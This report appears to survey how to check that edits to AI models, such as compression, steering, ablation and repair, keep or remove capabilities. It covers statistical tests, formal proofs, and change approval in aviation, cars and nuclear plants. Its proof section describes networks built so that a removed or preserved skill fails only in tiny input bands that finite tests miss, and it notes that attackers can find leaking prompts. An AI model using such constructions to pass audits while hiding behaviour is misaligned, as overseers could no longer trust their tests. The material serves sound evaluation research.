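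Singh also tested whether results depend on the small sample of text that GPTQ and a rival method, AWQ, use to decide how to compress a model. Singh compressed four models with both methods, using five different samples from the same collection of web text, and tested them on MMLU and GSM8K. In five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the choice of sample determined which method scored higher. The MMLU scores of one model compressed with GPTQ varied by 6.4 points. A company therefore has to test the exact file it will deploy, rather than rely on a test of "GPTQ at 4 bits" in general, and test again if it repeats the compression with a different sample.

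Scoring settings can matter just as much. In the case where a different answer filter more than doubled a GSM8K score, the stricter filter had rejected answers written with a dollar sign, such as "$18". In a smaller test on an uncompressed model, Singh changed settings such as the format of the prompt and the number of examples in it. These changes altered 0.8 to 1.1 times as many results as compression did. If the company scores its two models with different settings, it could mistake the effect of the settings for a change in the model, or miss a real change.

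Singh proposes that every claim of equivalence come with five lines of evidence. The company could fill them in as follows for its second test.

| Singh's five lines | The company's report on billing questions |
|---|---|
| Declare a margin | Two points, set before the test |
| Run a paired test at that margin | Loss of 0.55 points, upper limit 1.86: passes |
| Report churn beside the net change | 14% churn: 160 correct answers lost, 148 gained |
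| Compare the sample size with the number required | 2,200 questions used, 2,164 required for non-inferiority |
| Release the results for each question | One file with both models' answers and scores |

The fourth line also shows that the company planned enough questions to test for non-inferiority but not for equivalence, which would have needed about 800 more for 80% power. If the questions contain customers' data, the company may have to give the last item to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement instead of publishing it.

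### Requiring every slice to pass

Zhang and colleagues propose a simple rule for combining results from many slices. A company names its slices and margins in advance, uses one set of data to choose a single altered model, and then compares that model with the original on new data. It releases the altered model only if every slice passes a non-inferiority test. If any slice fails, it keeps the original model unchanged.

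This rule needs no correction for the number of slices tested. Statisticians usually make each test stricter when they run many, because every extra test is another chance of a false positive. But if the altered model has lost more than the margin on French billing questions, the company can release it only if that slice passes by mistake. The chance of this is at most 5%, whatever happens on the other slices. The same reasoning works if several slices are harmed or if their results are correlated.

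Each added slice makes a good model harder to release, because the model could fail on it through bad luck. Zhang and colleagues simulated a model whose average score had risen by one point on every slice, with a margin of two points.

| Questions per slice | Released with 1 slice | Released with 8 slices | Released with 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 48% | 0.4% | 0% |
| 512 | 96% | 69% | 24% |
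| 2,048 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

They also simulated a harmful model that had lost 2.2 points on one of 32 slices and gained 8 points on each of the others. With 512 questions per slice, the rule allowed its release in 2.6% of trials. A second rule, which allowed release unless some slice showed statistically significant harm, allowed it in 99.7%. The second rule included the usual correction for 32 tests, which made harm harder to detect, but with a single slice and no correction it still allowed the harmful model's release in 92.7% of trials. The loss was only slightly larger than the margin, and the second rule would block release more often if the loss were much larger.

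The guarantee also depends on how the company picks the model it tests. Engineers often try many versions, such as twenty steering strengths, and keep the best one. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 versions that all slightly exceeded the margin and tested each on 2,048 questions. When the company could release any version that passed, it released a harmful one in 97.5% of trials, although each test was valid by itself. The company can avoid this by using separate data to choose one version before the final test. If it wants to test all 100, it can divide the 5% error rate among them, which lowered harmful releases to 3.0% of trials in the simulation. It can also test the versions in an order fixed in advance and stop at the first failure.

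The same problem arises when a model fails a test and engineers adjust it until it passes on the same questions. They need either new test data for each attempt or a plan for repeated testing that they set before the first attempt. For a company that updates its model every week, new data may cost more than the computing.

Zhang and colleagues also tried the procedure on a real task, but it never released a new model. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, treated each digit as a slice and allowed a loss of three points. In five runs, they continued training on the digits 0 to 4 only, which reduced overall accuracy from 94.8% to 73.0%. They then blended the old and new weights and proposed the best blend, but every proposal failed the final test. In five more runs, they continued training on all ten digits, which raised accuracy to 95.9%. The blends they proposed were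 nearly as accurate, but they also failed.

The main reason was that each digit had only 35 to 37 test images. The researchers also used Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that scores lie within a known range. With 36 images, this bound adds about 41 points of uncertainty, and getting below three points would take about 6,660 images per digit. The bound does not depend on how rarely the two models disagree. If the churn were 5%, about 340 images per digit should be enough according to the sample-size formula. That is still nearly ten times as many as they had.

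Falling back on the original model guarantees that the update does no harm, but it discards any improvement. The support company's customers would keep getting an assistant that flatters them. So far, only simulations have shown the procedure's benefits, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that it works for large language models with realistic amounts of test data.

### Failures too rare to see

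Some failures, such as reading out another customer's card number, are so serious that even a rate of one in a thousand is too high. A test will often find no such failures, and the company then needs to know how high the true rate could still be. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives p ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. Zero failures in 300 trials therefore shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

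A single failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the company would then need about 47,000 trials to make the same claim. It also needs a reliable way to recognise failures. If its automatic grader catches only 80% of leaks, zero detected leaks in 30,000 trials shows only that the true leak rate is below about one in 8,000.

This bound applies to the altered model alone and doesn't show whether the change made leaks more common. Suppose the original model leaks once in 10,000 conversations, and the company wants to show that the rate has not doubled. If the two models leak in different conversations, the churn is about 0.0002 and the margin is 0.0001. The sample-size formula gives roughly 124,000 conversations, four times as many as the simple bound requires.

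The company needs fewer trials if it knows which conversations can produce a leak. If the assistant has access to a card number in only 1% of conversations, and can't leak one otherwise, the company can test those conversations alone. A leak rate below 1% among them means a rate below one in 10,000 overall, so 300 trials without a leak are enough. But the company must establish from the system's design that card numbers are unavailable in the other 99%, because the 300 trials don't test them.

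Neither calculation covers someone who is trying to make the assistant fail. The 3/n bound applies to conversations drawn at random from the same source as the test, but an attacker searches for a wording that works and reuses it. Even if thirty thousand ordinary conversations produce no leak, a particular prompt could still produce one every time.

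## Can preservation be proved instead of tested?

A proof, unlike a test, can support a claim about every possible input, including those that only an attacker would try. In an October 2026 preprint, Uddin and colleagues edited small networks by switching off the part that supports one skill. They then proved that, for every input in a region, this skill was gone and another had survived.

### From a claim to a proof

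Their simplest networks take a few numbers between 0 and 1, pass them through one hidden layer and give one output per skill. Each hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of the inputs and returns that sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. A skill is on when its output is above zero. A claim is that a given output has a given sign throughout a box-shaped region of inputs. Preserving skill B, for example, means that its output stays above zero where the skill should be on and never rises above zero where it should be off.

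To prove a claim, researchers give its negation to Z3, a solver that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. If Z3 finds an input that satisfies the negation, that input is a counterexample to the claim. If it shows that no such input exists, the claim is proved.

For example, a network might have one input x and one neuron, whose output is max(0, 0.5 − x). To prove that the output is above zero for every x from 0 to 0.2, the solver searches that interval for an x with an output of zero or less. It splits the neuron into two cases. If 0.5 − x is positive, the output equals 0.5 − x, so it is above zero. If 0.5 − x isn't positive, x is at least 0.5, which is outside the interval. Neither case gives a counterexample, so the claim is proved.

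The certified radius is how far the region can grow in every direction before the claim fails. Here the claim fails once the interval reaches 0.5, so the radius is 0.3. For larger networks, the solver finds the radius by repeatedly halving the search range. If the search covers radii up to 1 and stops at a precision of 0.001, it takes at most 12 proofs.

### Why a finite test cannot replace the proof

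Uddin and colleagues also prove that no finite deterministic black-box test can certify the removal of a skill. A black-box test uses only the network's outputs, and a deterministic one involves no randomness, though each input may depend on earlier outputs.

The argument uses the gaps between test inputs. Because there are finitely many of them, some interval of x-values contains none. Three neurons are enough to build a narrow "tent" inside that interval:

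t(x) = β [ρ(x − c + w) − 2ρ(x − c) + ρ(x − c − w)], where ρ(z) = max(0, z)

The tent t(x) rises from zero at c − w to a peak of βw at c, falls back to zero at c + w, and is zero elsewhere. Suppose the network adds the tent minus half its peak height, t(x) − βw/2, to skill A's output. After an edit removes A's main circuit, only this term remains. With β = 1,000 and w = 0.0006, it equals −0.3 at every test input, so A appears to be gone, but it equals +0.3 at c, where A still works.

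Uddin and colleagues built such a network and tested the edit on a grid of 40,401 points, 0.002 apart in each direction, and on 300 random inputs. Every test showed that A was gone, and the solver proved that B was preserved. But the solver also found an input for which A still worked, which lay in a band 0.0006 wide between two grid points.

Choosing the inputs adaptively doesn't help. Someone could run the test on a network that has lost the skill, record every input used, and add a tent between them. The new network gives the same answers on those inputs, so it passes too.

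Ordinary training can also produce such cases. Among 160 trained networks with four or five inputs, the researchers found three edits that passed a full grid, 1,000 random inputs and the preservation checks, even though the skill survived somewhere. They found none among 160 networks with two or three inputs. None of two million random inputs landed in the regions where the skill survived, which puts the size of those regions below about 1.5 millionths of the input space. Ordinary users would hardly ever reach regions that small, but an attacker searching for them might.

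The theorem doesn't cover tests that choose their inputs at random, because nobody can place the tent to avoid inputs that haven't been chosen yet. Such a test still detects the change only with some probability. The band in the constructed example takes up about 0.15% of the grid's width, so 300 random inputs would miss it 64% of the time. The theorem also doesn't cover white-box analysis, which uses the weights, as the solver's proofs do.

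A language model's prompts are sequences of separate tokens, so testing every prompt is possible in principle. But GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, which gives about 10⁴⁷ possible ten-token prompts.

### The same gap for preserved skills

The published theorem is about removal, while the support company claims that other skills have survived. The argument below mirrors the theorem's, but it is this report's own derivation, not the paper's.

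Suppose skill B's main circuit gives an output of 0.5 throughout the region where B should be on. A second group of neurons subtracts a tent of height 0.6, and a third group adds the same tent back. The tents cancel, so the original network's output is 0.5 everywhere in the region. Now suppose the third group belongs to the circuit the edit removes. The edited network still gives 0.5 at every test input, but it gives −0.1 at the centre of the tent. If the tent is as wide as before, B now fails in a band 0.0002 wide.

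This works for any finite set of test inputs, since there is always a gap between them. The dip only has to be deeper than B's highest output in the region, and a narrower tent makes the failing band as small as desired. An adaptive test would also miss the edit, for the same reason as before. Even a test that compares the exact outputs of the original and edited networks would find no difference. The argument shows that such an edit can exist, but not how often training produces one.

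### Why ablation can be free of side effects and steering often isn't

A proof can show, without any search, that some edits have no side effects on a particular skill. In a network with one hidden layer, B's output is a weighted sum of the hidden neurons' activations, plus a constant. Ablating a neuron fixes its activation at zero. If that neuron has a weight of zero in B's sum, B's output stays the same for every input. Ablating a circuit that shares no neurons with B therefore has no side effect on B.

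Steering adds a fixed vector to the neurons' weighted sums. Suppose two neurons are active, with weights of 0.5 and −1 in B's output, and steering adds a dose s to each. B's output then changes by 0.5s − s = −0.5s. If the output was 2 before steering, it reaches zero at a dose of 4. The shift is proportional to the dose until a neuron switches on or off, after which the slope can change. Steering has no side effect on B if it changes only neurons that B's output doesn't depend on. However, a common choice of vector is the difference between average activations on two sets of examples, which usually includes neurons that B's output does depend on.

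Uddin and colleagues measured this on a toy network whose two skills use separate neurons. Skill B should be on when the second input is above 0.5. The claim covers inputs from 0.6 upwards, so the largest possible radius is about 0.1.

| Edit | Certified radius of skill B |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0996 |
| Ablation | 0.0996 |
| Steering, dose 4 | 0.0908 |
| Steering, dose 16 | 0.0656 |

At higher doses, B eventually failed inside the original region. The near-linear fall in the radius was measured rather than proved, because the theorem covers only the shift in B's output at each input. A higher dose also doesn't always remove a skill more effectively. In one constructed example, a dose of 1 removes the skill, 2 brings it back and 2.5 removes it again.

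Ablation can have side effects too when skills share parts of a network. In a small transformer, the researchers proved that B survived the ablation of A's circuit and was still on wherever it should be. But B's radius fell from 0.0344 to 0.0125, so much less noise could now break it. No amount of steering in that transformer both removed A and preserved B.

### How large a network the proofs can cover

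The computation needed for exact proofs grows quickly, because each neuron that can be on or off may double the number of cases. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, explain that the problem is NP-complete, so a method that always reaches an answer may need exponentially more time as the network grows. Uddin and colleagues reached this limit with small transformers. One proof took 230 seconds for a transformer 8 numbers wide with inputs of six tokens. At a width of 12, the solver reached its 300-second time limit without finishing.

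Bound propagation computes, layer by layer, a range that is certain to contain each output for every input in the region, so it doesn't need to search through cases. If the whole range is above zero, this proves the claim. If the range includes zero, the claim may still be true, but the result is inconclusive.

The width of the range depends on what the method tracks. Suppose x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and a network computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, then adds y₁ and y₂. The result is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. The simplest method records only that y₁ and y₂ each lie between −2 and 2, so it gives a range from −4 to 4. CROWN, a tighter method, expresses the bounds in terms of the original inputs and gets the exact range here. In deep networks, even CROWN's ranges can become too wide to prove anything.

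Uddin and colleagues used CROWN to handle a two-layer transformer of width 64 with the standard components that their exact solver can't encode. They also searched for inputs that would break each claim.

| Claim | Proved up to a radius of | Broken by an attack at |
|---|---|---|
| Skill A removed | 0.0091 | 0.03 |
| Skill B preserved, one region | 0.0079 | 0.05 |
| Skill B preserved, other region | 0.0098 | 0.1 |

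These radii measure noise added to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens. The smallest swap of one token for another moves an embedding by 2.94, about 324 times the certified radius, so the proof doesn't show what happens if a user changes a single word. The exact proofs for the smaller transformer don't have this gap because they cover every possible sequence of tokens.

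The skills must also have a decidable definition, meaning a program can always determine whether an output is right. One of the paper's skills is recognising whether a text contains more opening quotation marks than closing ones. The support company could write such a definition for "never print a stored card number", but not for "explain the invoice clearly".

### Proving that two networks agree

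Differential verification tries to prove that a compressed network behaves like the original by comparing the two directly. The strictest version, described in the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), requires both networks to give the same label to every possible image, which is highly unlikely to hold in practice. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) therefore uses two definitions limited to a chosen set of inputs. One requires the outputs to differ by no more than a tolerance ε, and the other requires the highest-scoring class to be the same.

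Proving bounds on each network separately isn't enough to show that they agree. If both outputs lie between 0 and 1, those bounds allow a difference of 1 even when the networks are identical. *NeuroDiff* (2020) bounds the difference between the two networks neuron by neuron, for every input within given ranges. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, propose a form of equivalence based on confidence, which can cover large parts of the input space instead of small neighbourhoods around chosen inputs. This seems well suited to compression, which mostly changes answers when the top two options are close, though the guarantee is least likely to cover the answers that do change.

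### Building the guarantee into the edit

Provable repair makes preservation a condition of the edit. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) presents an algorithm that takes a list of inputs with required outputs and looks for the smallest change to one layer that meets every requirement. The algorithm reports when no change to that layer can meet them all.

*WARP* (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to transformers that classify text. The method corrects a set of wrong answers while keeping a minimum gap between the scores of the right class and the next-highest class on a "remain set" of examples whose answers must not change. It approximates the effect of each weight change as linear, then checks the finished network exactly. Each corrected example gets a certified radius, but those in the remain set do not.

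WARP does not always guarantee that the original model's answers are preserved. If the chosen layer has too little influence on the answers, the method first fine-tunes that layer and the classifier after it. The guarantee then covers the fine-tuned model's answers on the remain set, so an answer that changed during fine-tuning counts as preserved. To detect such changes, a company would have to compare the final model with the one it had before fine-tuning.

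In *FORGE*, the same group extended the method to models that generate text (Hsu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). *FORGE* looks for the token at which a reply becomes toxic and edits the weights to favour a harmless alternative. One of its two editing methods changes only the last matrix, which turns activations into a score for each token. With the activations fixed, the gap between two tokens' scores is linear in these weights, so the method can guarantee a minimum gap without approximation. *FORGE* then generates the whole reply again and undoes the edit if a toxicity classifier scores the new reply as more toxic than the old one.

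In tests on five open language models, FORGE reduced bias and toxicity more than fine-tuning did, with only a small rise in perplexity. Its guarantee is much narrower. It covers a particular token position with particular activations, so it doesn't apply if a customer words the request differently.

### Proving a minimum accuracy

A proof can also guarantee a minimum average score for a model. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 one-layer transformers to name the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. There are only 16.8 million possible inputs, so the researchers could prove the models' accuracy by testing every input. The average accuracy was 99.92%.

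They then looked for shorter proofs based on how the networks compute their answers. One needed about four million times less computation, but guaranteed an average accuracy of only 95.31%. A still shorter one guaranteed 70.2%. Their main obstacle was the parts of each network that they couldn't explain. A proof has to assume these parts combine in the worst possible way, even if they mostly cancel in practice.

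These proofs concern unedited networks, but the same method could establish a minimum accuracy for an altered one. To support a claim of preservation, that minimum would have to be close to the altered model's actual accuracy. If the original model's accuracy is 99.92% and the company can prove only that the altered model's is at least 95.31%, it can't rule out a loss of 4.6 points.

### What has been certified on pretrained language models

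According to *BEAVER* (2025), researchers generally consider sound verification of large language models infeasible because of their size. Existing certificates for these models therefore cover fewer inputs than a full proof would, or use estimates instead of bounds.

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) issues certificates for models with up to three billion weights, but each certificate covers only a fixed list of prompts. The method copies a transformer's layers into a simple format, runs the copy and the original on the prompts, and records the largest difference between them. The certificate includes cryptographic hashes (fingerprints of the files) so that anyone can confirm they have the same files and repeat the calculation. Andric calls this "empirical local soundness" and does not claim a bound for other inputs.

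Andric also tried to extend the result to every input by calculating how much each layer could magnify an error. For five layers of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, these limits were between 160,000 and 600,000. An error of 0.002 in the first layer, multiplied by the limits for the other four, comes to about 6 × 10¹⁸, but the largest error on the test prompts was 2.13.

BlockCert can also certify an edit. Andric scaled part of one TinyLlama layer to a third of its strength and tested the model on 24 prompts. The edited model refused three of the 12 harmful requests, up from none, and its score on the 12 harmless ones barely changed. The certificate records these results, and the final activations moved by at most 42.23. Uddin and colleagues object that such a number measures how far the outputs moved but not which behaviour changed. A skill may survive a large shift or be lost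 after a small one.

In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that no small amount of noise in the embeddings could change the next token predicted by GPT-2 small, which has 124 million weights. They succeeded in 45 of 50 cases when they compared only the 20 most probable tokens, and in 20 of 50 when they included the whole vocabulary. The noise was again much smaller than the distance between two tokens.

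Their bounds through several layers also depend on an error term that they estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor. They found no counterexample in 450 checks, but because the bound is estimated, this doesn't prove that none exists. They also derived a looser bound that doesn't require sampling. They did not certify any edits to these pretrained models.

The methods that work on the largest models give the narrowest guarantees.

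| Work | What it guarantees | Inputs covered | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uddin and colleagues | One skill removed, another preserved | Every input in a region | Two layers, width 64 |
| Teuber and colleagues | Two networks agree | Inputs on which the network is confident | Small feed-forward networks |
| Gross and colleagues | Minimum average accuracy | All inputs | One layer, width 32 |
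| Hsu and colleagues (WARP) | Listed answers corrected or kept | A list of examples | Transformer text classifiers |
| Hsu and colleagues (FORGE) | Minimum gap between token scores | Repaired token positions | Open language models |
| Andric | Recorded differences can be reproduced | A list of prompts | 3 billion weights |

BEAVER bounds the probability that a model's output follows a rule. It extends partial answers token by token and adds up their probabilities. Suppose answers with a total probability of 97% are known to follow the rule, 1% are known to break it and 2% are unresolved. The model then follows the rule with a probability between 97% and 99%, and extending more answers narrows the interval. The support company could calculate these intervals for the original and altered models on its most sensitive prompts, but it would have to repeat the calculation for every new prompt.

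## How do aviation, road vehicles and nuclear power approve a change to a certified system?

Aircraft, cars and nuclear plants go through many software changes over their working lives, and repeating the whole approval each time would be impractical. Regulators therefore let the approval holder work out which parts a change can affect and repeat only the tests for those parts. Everything else keeps its original approval. If this approach worked for AI models, the support company could alter its assistant every week and retest only a few functions.

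### Following one change through an aircraft's software

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft design by issuing a type certificate. For software, most applicants follow DO-178C, a 2011 industry standard that the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts as one way to show compliance. Under DO-178C, engineers write down what the software must do and trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. Before modifying approved software, they carry out a change-impact analysis, which documents what the change can affect and which tests they must repeat.

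The FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2003) described this analysis step by step. The agency replaced that order in 2018, but the steps are still a good guide. The FAA's *Best Practices for Airborne Software Development Assurance* (2017) has a similar but shorter list.

Suppose an aircraft's low-fuel warning flickers when turbulence makes the fuel slosh, so engineers add a filter that averages the sensor's readings over the last eight seconds. Under a written requirement, the warning must appear within ten seconds of the fuel dropping below a set level. When fuel falls steadily, an eight-second average lags about four seconds behind. If the warning used to take seven seconds, it will now take about eleven, breaking a requirement the engineers didn't intend to affect. Averaging over four seconds adds only about two seconds, which keeps the warning within the limit, so the engineers choose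 that instead.

| What the engineers examine | What they find | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | The filter delays the warning and the estimate of remaining range | Add a test of the delay |
| Code and data flow | The warning and range modules are unchanged but read the filter's output | Repeat the tests of both |
| Timing and memory | Spare processor time falls from 15% to 12% | Confirm that every task still finishes on time |
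| Partitioning | The fuel-pump controller has its own memory and processor time, and reads nothing from the filter | Keep its earlier test results |

The third row matters because a slow filter could delay functions that don't use the fuel reading. The FAA (2003) gave a timing margin below 10% as an example of an adverse impact. It also treated new compiler settings as a change that needs analysis, even if the source code stays the same.

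The engineers can save work on the pump controller by keeping its existing approval. In its guidance on older systems, the FAA allowed software to keep its approval if the change neither modified it nor affected it through control flow, data flow, memory or timing. The engineers have to show that the pump controller meets this condition, and can't assume it does just because it has a different purpose.

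### Which changes need approval first

Under the federal rules in the eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates*, a change is minor if it has no appreciable effect on characteristics that affect airworthiness, such as weight, strength or reliability. All other changes are major. For a major change, the applicant must show the FAA that the change and the areas it affects comply with the rules. For a minor one, the FAA can accept a method in advance and let the company apply it before submitting any data. The fuel filter would probably be major, because it changes a warning that pilots rely on. An adjustment within a range the FAA has already approved may be minor.

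The FAA ruled out deciding this by counting lines of code, which is no better a guide than counting changed weights.

In the 2003 order, the FAA also warned about settings that airlines may adjust themselves. If several settings can affect safety, testing each one across its range is usually not enough, because some combinations may be unsafe and there are too many to test. The FAA generally accepted only sets of values that had been verified together. Similarly, a company that combines an adapter, a steering vector and new standing instructions should test the combination it will deploy because, as Anand found, changes can do far more damage together than separately.

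Under the FAA's changed product rule, 14 CFR 21.101, a change and the areas it affects must normally meet today's safety standards, not those in force when the FAA approved the original aircraft. *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2000), which introduced the rule, explains that manufacturers were producing fewer completely new designs and making more changes to old ones. The rule makes exceptions for changes that are not significant, for unaffected areas, and for cases where the newer standard would be impractical or add little safety. The FAA amended the wording in 2012 because the old text referred to the whole "changed product". *Type Certification Procedures for Changed Products* (2013) says the aim was to evaluate the change and its effects without certifying the entire aircraft again.

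A change is automatically significant if the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. The FAA must also consider earlier relevant changes, which makes it harder to split a large redesign into small steps. If a change is so extensive that nearly everything needs investigating again, the eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate* requires an application for a new certificate.

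### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX was a changed version of an older aircraft, certified under an amended type certificate. One new function, MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), automatically pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

Boeing first designed MCAS for unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It activated only when the aircraft had both a high angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) and a high g-force, and it could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. During flight testing in 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and dropped the g-force condition. Without that condition, a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor could trigger MCAS. It could also activate again after the pilots had corrected it.

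Boeing had rated an unintended activation as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". A 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly. But Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced a faulty sensor together with all the alerts it triggers. The US Department of Transportation's Inspector General reported in 2020 that Boeing had not given the FAA certification documents detailing the 2016 change. FAA flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers said they did not.

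False sensor readings activated MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, reported in 2019 that MCAS had not been evaluated as a complete, integrated function in the certification documents. It recommended that regulators revise the changed product rules to require that every change be assessed in the context of the whole aircraft.

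Change-impact analysis therefore fails if the change keeps growing after the assessment, or if the people who judge the risk aren't told. The support company could make the first mistake by testing its safety behaviours at one steering strength and then doubling the strength because customers still complain about flattery. The earlier results would no longer apply, even though the steering vector's direction hadn't changed.

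### Software updates for road vehicles

In countries that use type approval, an authority tests a representative vehicle, and the manufacturer may then sell others of the same type. Software updates complicate this because they can change a car years after it is sold. Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, explains that UN Regulation 156, in force since January 2021, is meant to keep the software compliant with the approval.

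The regulation requires each manufacturer to have a software update management system, a set of procedures for preparing, checking and recording updates. An authority assesses these procedures and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years (UN, 2021). Under the procedures, the manufacturer must identify every software version in an approved system, along with integrity data such as a cryptographic hash. It must also identify which other systems depend on the updated one.

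Vehicle manufacturers use a software identification number, the RXSWIN, to link software to an approval. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation, so R79SWIN refers to the steering rules in Regulation 79. If three control units contribute to steering, one R79SWIN can represent the approved combination of their software. The manufacturer must update the RXSWIN when a software change leads to an extended or new approval. A bug fix that doesn't affect the approval changes the file's hash but not necessarily the R79SWIN.

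Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), a vehicle manufacturer must first judge whether a software update affects the vehicle's type approval. It checks whether the approval documents need changing, whether earlier test results still cover the modified vehicle, and whether a changed function affects the approval. Suppose an update makes lane-keeping assistance turn the wheel more firmly. If the original test measured the steering force, its result no longer covers the car, and the manufacturer may need an extension of the approval before release. The manufacturer must also record the update's purpose, which functions it may affect, whether the manufacturer sought approval for it, and that it passed its tests.

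If an update fails or is interrupted, the vehicle must be able to restore the previous software or enter a safe state. This requirement doesn't cover updates that install correctly but make the car behave worse. The manufacturer has to catch those through testing or reports from the road.

The regulation now covers much of the European market. According to the Vehicle Certification Agency's *Cyber Security and Software Updating*, it has applied to all new whole-vehicle approvals since July 2024. Since July 2026, it has also applied to new complete vehicles if the manufacturer updates type-approved characteristics after registration.

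Regulators are still working out how to apply it. A German report collected by GlobalAutoRegs describes a case in which one authority certified the management system and another approved the vehicle, which caused problems with assessment and enforcement. A proposal from May 2026 would amend 13 UN regulations to add provisions on software identification and updates.

A company could easily adopt version records and hashes for its AI model, but finding an equivalent for the technical regulation is harder. Vehicle steering has a regulation with defined tests, so a manufacturer can ask whether the old results still apply after a change. For a capability such as "explains invoices clearly", the company has to write both the requirement and the test.

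### Changes to a nuclear plant

A Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) rule, 10 CFR 50.59, lets US nuclear operators make many changes without prior approval. Operators compare each change with the updated final safety analysis report, which describes the plant's design, the accidents it must withstand and the analyses showing that it can.

The operator begins with a screening. Under NEI 96-07, an industry guide that the NRC has endorsed, it asks whether the change could adversely affect any of the following:

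- a design function described in the safety report
- the way operators perform or control that function
- an analysis showing that the function will work

If the answer is no each time, the operator records its reasons and can usually proceed. Otherwise, it evaluates the change against eight criteria in the rule. It needs a licence amendment first if the change would do any of these things:

- cause more than a minimal increase in the frequency or consequences of an accident the report already covers
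- cause more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of a malfunction in equipment important to safety
- make possible a new type of accident, or a malfunction with a different result from those in the report
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that contains radioactive material
- depart from the method of evaluation described in the report

The first three items each combine two criteria. The operator also needs an amendment if the change alters the technical specifications in the plant's licence. For changes that don't need an amendment, the operator keeps a written evaluation and sends the NRC a summary at least every 24 months.

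The last criterion is especially relevant to AI. It stops an operator from freely switching to a more favourable calculation to make a change look safe. A company should likewise justify any new scoring method for its model, given how much Singh's scores depended on the answer filter.

"Minimal" has a numerical meaning in some cases. NEI 96-07 treats an increase in an accident's calculated radiation dose as minimal if it is no more than a tenth of the gap between the current dose and the regulatory limit. If the current dose is 5 rem and the limit is 25, the dose may rise by 2 rem, and the next change is then measured from 7 rem. Ten changes that each use the full allowance would use up about 65% of the original gap, unless the dose first reaches a lower guideline value set for that particular accident. A company that compares each AI model only with the previous version can likewise accept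 small losses of capability that add up to a large one.

Digital equipment also makes it harder to rely on backups. A plant may have several redundant control channels, but if they all run the same software, one fault could disable them all. In its 2018 guidance on digital upgrades, the NRC therefore asks operators to consider such common-cause failures. The support company would have the same weakness if its altered model both wrote answers and checked them for mistakes, because an edit that damaged the model's knowledge of the refund policy could cause it to write wrong answers and then miss the errors.

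### Does partial retesting work for neural networks?

In all three industries, partial retesting depends on records and barriers that a neural network's weights largely lack.

| What partial retesting needs | Certified system | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Written requirements | A warning appears within ten seconds | Some rules exist, but most useful behaviour has no specification |
| Separable parts | The pump controller has its own memory and processor time | Different functions use the same matrices |
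| Traceable interfaces | Engineers can list every module that reads the filter's output | Later layers combine activations in ways nobody can fully list |

Structural coverage, another aviation method, is also much less useful for language models. Engineers use it to check whether their tests have exercised a program's statements and branches. In conventional software, a coverage report would reveal a branch for low fuel that no test had reached. But a language model runs much the same sequence of matrix operations whether it is discussing refunds or painkillers, so a few prompts can exercise nearly all the code while testing almost none of what the weights have learned.

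Certified systems can also have hidden connections that experts miss, as they did with MCAS. But aircraft engineers can inspect the interfaces, add barriers and test those barriers separately. The best tools for a language model, such as gradients and side-effect forecasts, only estimate what a change will affect, so protected functions still need to be tested.

A network with provably separate circuits, like some of the small ones that Uddin and colleagues edited, would be an exception, but nobody has shown that the useful functions of a large language model are separated in this way. After a change to shared weights, the company should therefore repeat its tests of every protected function and rely on earlier results only for components outside the model.

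### What the machine-learning standards propose instead

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its main substitute for conventional software assurance "learning assurance". Its 2024 concept paper for machine learning asks developers to define the conditions in which a model will operate, show that the training and test data represent those conditions, and verify both the trained model and the version installed on the aircraft. The guidance covers only models whose weights stay fixed after approval. If a developer can't fully explain or verify a model, EASA suggests reducing the remaining risk, for example by monitoring the model's output and switching to a conventional backup.

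In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal based on this work, and accepted comments until February 2026. The proposal is not binding until EASA adopts it.

SAE and EUROCAE, which develop aviation standards, have been working on a joint process standard, ARP6983/ED-324, that would add machine learning to the existing process for aircraft software. It was still a draft in 2025. The planned first edition is limited to models trained before installation, so a retrained model counts as a new version to verify. After publication, regulators would still have to accept the standard as a means of compliance before it could have the role that DO-178C has.

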